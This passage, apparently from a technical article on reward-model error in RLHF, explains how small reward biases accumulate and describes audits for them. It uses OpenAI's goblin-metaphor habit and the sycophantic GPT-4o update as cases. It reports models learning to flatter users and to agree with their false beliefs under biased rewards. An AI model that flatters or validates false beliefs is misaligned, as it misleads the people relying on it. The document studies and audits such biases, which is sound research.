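| One reward model with a learned spread | one pass | some effects of contradictory labels | biases that the labels share |

The gate added less than 3% to training time over a baseline that also collected five verdicts, so this figure excludes the repeated judging. For that judging, the judge ran on 16 processors while Qwen3-4B trained on eight. Liu and colleagues' two judges cost \$4.46 for a run of 6,400 answers. A single, more expensive judge, GPT-4o, cost \$18.42 and produced a policy that scored 0.335, compared with 0.364 for the policy trained with the two judges.

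A developer can also save judge calls by judging fewer criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* predicts from a criterion's text how difficult it is and how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones, then judges the most informative criteria first. Judging half of them cut judge requests by 49% and left the average score within 0.1 points of ordinary training on the full rubric. With about as many requests as it takes to judge the full rubric once, a developer could judge that half twice and also estimate the noise.

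Repeated scoring is the most direct remedy for random error, and a gate helps when some criteria are much noisier than others. When judges disagree about particular answers, adding judges helps if all of them are equally acceptable. None of these methods works against a bias that all the judges or reward models share, because each relies on disagreement to find errors. Detecting such a bias requires evidence from outside the scoring system, such as the expert labels that Yin and colleagues collected on 100 training examples per benchmark.

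## Deployed systems: small reward biases that accumulated

A bias too small to notice in one pair of answers can still change a model, because training compares many pairs. Suppose a reward model gives an undeserved bonus to every answer that contains a playful metaphor, and the bonus is 5% of the standard deviation of the error in the gap between two scores. In the worked example with one rater, that standard deviation is 1.22 points, so the bonus is 0.06 points. If two answers are equally good and only one contains a playful metaphor, that answer wins 52% of the time.

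Averaging the gap over $n$ independent pairs divides the random error by $\sqrt{n}$ but leaves the bonus unchanged. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the error in one gap, the bonus lies this many standard errors from zero:

$$\frac{0.05\,\sigma}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = 0.05\sqrt{n}$$

After 100 pairs, that is half a standard error, too small to tell from chance. After 10,000 pairs, it is 5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce an average that large less than once in a million tries.

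Even a small training run comes close to this number. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a model on 1,600 arithmetic questions with eight answers to each. If half the answers to each question had some feature, comparing them with the other half would be as precise as comparing four independent pairs, or 6,400 pairs over the whole run. If only one answer in eight had the feature, the run would be equivalent to 2,800 pairs. A larger run, on 60,000 prompts, would provide 10,000 pairs if one prompt in six produced answers both with and without the feature.

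The calculation requires independent pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard formula for raters who work in clusters. If each cluster contributes $m$ labels that correlate at $\rho$, the effective number of labels is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With clusters of 200 labels and a within-cluster correlation of 0.1, 10,000 labels give only as much information as 478 independent ones, and the bonus is 1.1 standard errors from zero. An analyst could no longer distinguish it from the other errors that the labels share. But the bonus is as large as before, and training acts on both it and those other shared errors.

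A small bias in the reward can cause a much larger change in the policy's behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suppose that a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, who choose one kind of answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. This moves an even split to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the reward gap. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of such answers by $e^{0.12/\beta}$. Their share would rise from 1% to 1.3% at $\beta = 0.5$, and from 1% to 10% at $\beta = 0.05$. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has measured how strain affects preference labels.

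Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why a rare habit can grow unnoticed. When training is weak, a feature that appears in a share $p$ of answers and earns an average bonus $b$ grows by about

$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,b}{\beta}$$

With $b = 0.12$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a feature found in half of all answers gains 6 percentage points, while a feature found in one in 1,000 gains 0.02 points.

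### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of this kind in ChatGPT. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the chatbot's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, the company and its users noticed a bigger increase.

The goblin mentions came mainly in responses to users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

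OpenAI then took answers its models had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers with either word higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but creature mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. The company concluded that the habit had transferred to answers given without the prompt. It also described a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers were used for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training made the words more common still. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further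 investigation found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

An outside experiment suggests that this reuse may have mattered. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models, each with a different system prompt, on answers that always included the word "Goblin". After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the models mentioned goblins under many other prompts too. After training under a playful persona, the habit was mostly limited to that persona, and the mention rate was 62 percentage points lower under other prompts.

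Zhao and colleagues also trained models on goblin answers with no system prompt before training them under a persona. The average difference in mention rate between the persona and other prompts then fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of this drop is automatic, since the first stage had already taught the models to mention goblins without the persona. The training also favored the word much more strongly than a reward for style would, because every training answer contained it.

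OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

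### The audit as a measurement design

OpenAI's comparison is a simple way to look for systematic error:

1. Choose a feature, such as a word.
2. For each task, subtract the average score of the answers without the feature from the average score of those with it.
3. Average these differences over many tasks.

Comparing answers to the same task keeps differences in task difficulty from distorting the result. If answers with the feature are otherwise no better or worse, averaging over tasks then cancels random error and ordinary differences in quality, leaving the bonus for the feature.

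The audit can find this bonus because it changes the answers and keeps the feature. Scoring the same answers again cannot find it, because the bonus is the same every time. Even a perfectly measured gap between two answers would combine the bonus with any real difference in quality.

For the same reason, scoring new pairs reduces uncertainty more than rescoring old ones. In the worked example, universe scores have a variance of 0.25 and errors a variance of 0.75, so the gap between the scores of two randomly chosen answers has a standard deviation of 1.41. The average gap has a standard error of 0.014 if 10,000 pairs are scored once each, and 0.019 if the same number of scores is spread over 2,500 pairs scored four times each. After 10,000 pairs, the bonus of 0.06 is 4.3 standard errors from zero when real differences between answers are included, compared with 5 when only scoring error is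 counted.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether such an audit predicts what a model will do. They took questions in which the user states a false belief, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made agreement more likely on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less likely on the rest. A single average over all the questions could have hidden the problem, because corrections scored higher on most of them.

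An audit of this kind doesn't show why the reward is higher. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in general, which is what OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to encourage. The word could then have spread even if the reward model gave it no bonus at all. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a feature that can be read off the answer, the change in its average level $T$ over one training step is

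$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly an answer shows the feature, and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. The feature grows if it is more common among the answers that training makes more likely, whatever the reason.

Their arithmetic experiment produced such a habit even though the reward contained no error. Each multiple-choice question came with a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the hints were right 50% of the time, one of three trained models ended up following almost every wrong hint, as did two of three at both 75% and 90%. When the hints were right 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four options, the habit did not develop.

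A developer can test whether the word itself raises the reward by editing the answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes adding a behaviour to the lower-scoring answer or removing it from the higher-scoring one, then scoring the edited text with the same reward model. In the goblin case, this could mean replacing "a little goblin in the code" with "a little bug in the code". *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds a comparison with human judgments of the edited answers, because people may like the feature too.

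Comparing unedited answers shows which way a habit is likely to drift, while comparing edited answers shows whether a new reward model would fix it. Removing one biased feature can also shift the bias to others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that training then exploits features that correlate with the first, and that scores on a fixed set of answers can look the same whether the bias has gone or moved. A developer should therefore repeat the audit on answers from the newly trained policy.

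The audit also works only if someone suspects the right feature. OpenAI checked for goblins because a safety researcher had happened to see a few. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### How large was the goblin bias?

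OpenAI did not publish the average difference in score units, the number of datasets or the number of answers in each. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with creature answers averaging higher in 16 of them. If creature words made no difference and the datasets were independent, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 5 would occur about 3% of the time. OpenAI picked out this reward because it stood out from others, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely, but goblins were also concentrated under the Nerdy personality, which pointed to the same reward.

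The percentage gives almost no information about the size of the bias. If the true bonus were the same in every dataset, 76.2% of results would be positive with a bonus of 5% of the gaps' standard deviation and about 200 pairs per dataset, or with a bonus ten times as large and two pairs per dataset.

OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors, which suggests a large bias. The gaps may have exceeded the error of a single score, in which case the bias could have been detected without pooling scores. Treating small gaps as ties, which worked against the planted preference for hedging, might then have had no effect on how often goblins appeared. OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned scores into advantages, so the case is no evidence that normalization magnified the bias.

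### The GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

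Suppose the main reward scores flattering answers 0.10 points lower than others, and each of three changes shifts that gap by 0.04 in favour of flattery. With any one change, flattering answers still score 0.06 points lower. With all three, they score 0.02 points higher, so training starts to encourage them. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published no effect sizes for the real changes. Testing the changes one at a time can detect the danger only if the tests measure how far each one shifts the gap, because no single change makes flattering answers score higher than others.

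OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, in which some users got the new model and others the old one. Small tests easily miss small differences, since detecting a 51% preference takes about 26,000 votes by Lee's formula. A larger test would probably still not have stopped this release, because the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The test relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward, so it shared the reward's bias, and adding users would have made the result more precise without removing that bias.

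Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistaken belief in the prompt. This may explain why ChatGPT's thumbs ratings favour flattery, since users rate the answers to their own prompts.

In its accounts of the two cases, OpenAI gives no figures for how much its reward scores change when it scores the same answer again, so outsiders can't compare either bias with the error in a single score.

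The best warning about the GPT-4o update came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the A/B test and other evaluations looked good. Its release checks did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it would add such a test and would let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.
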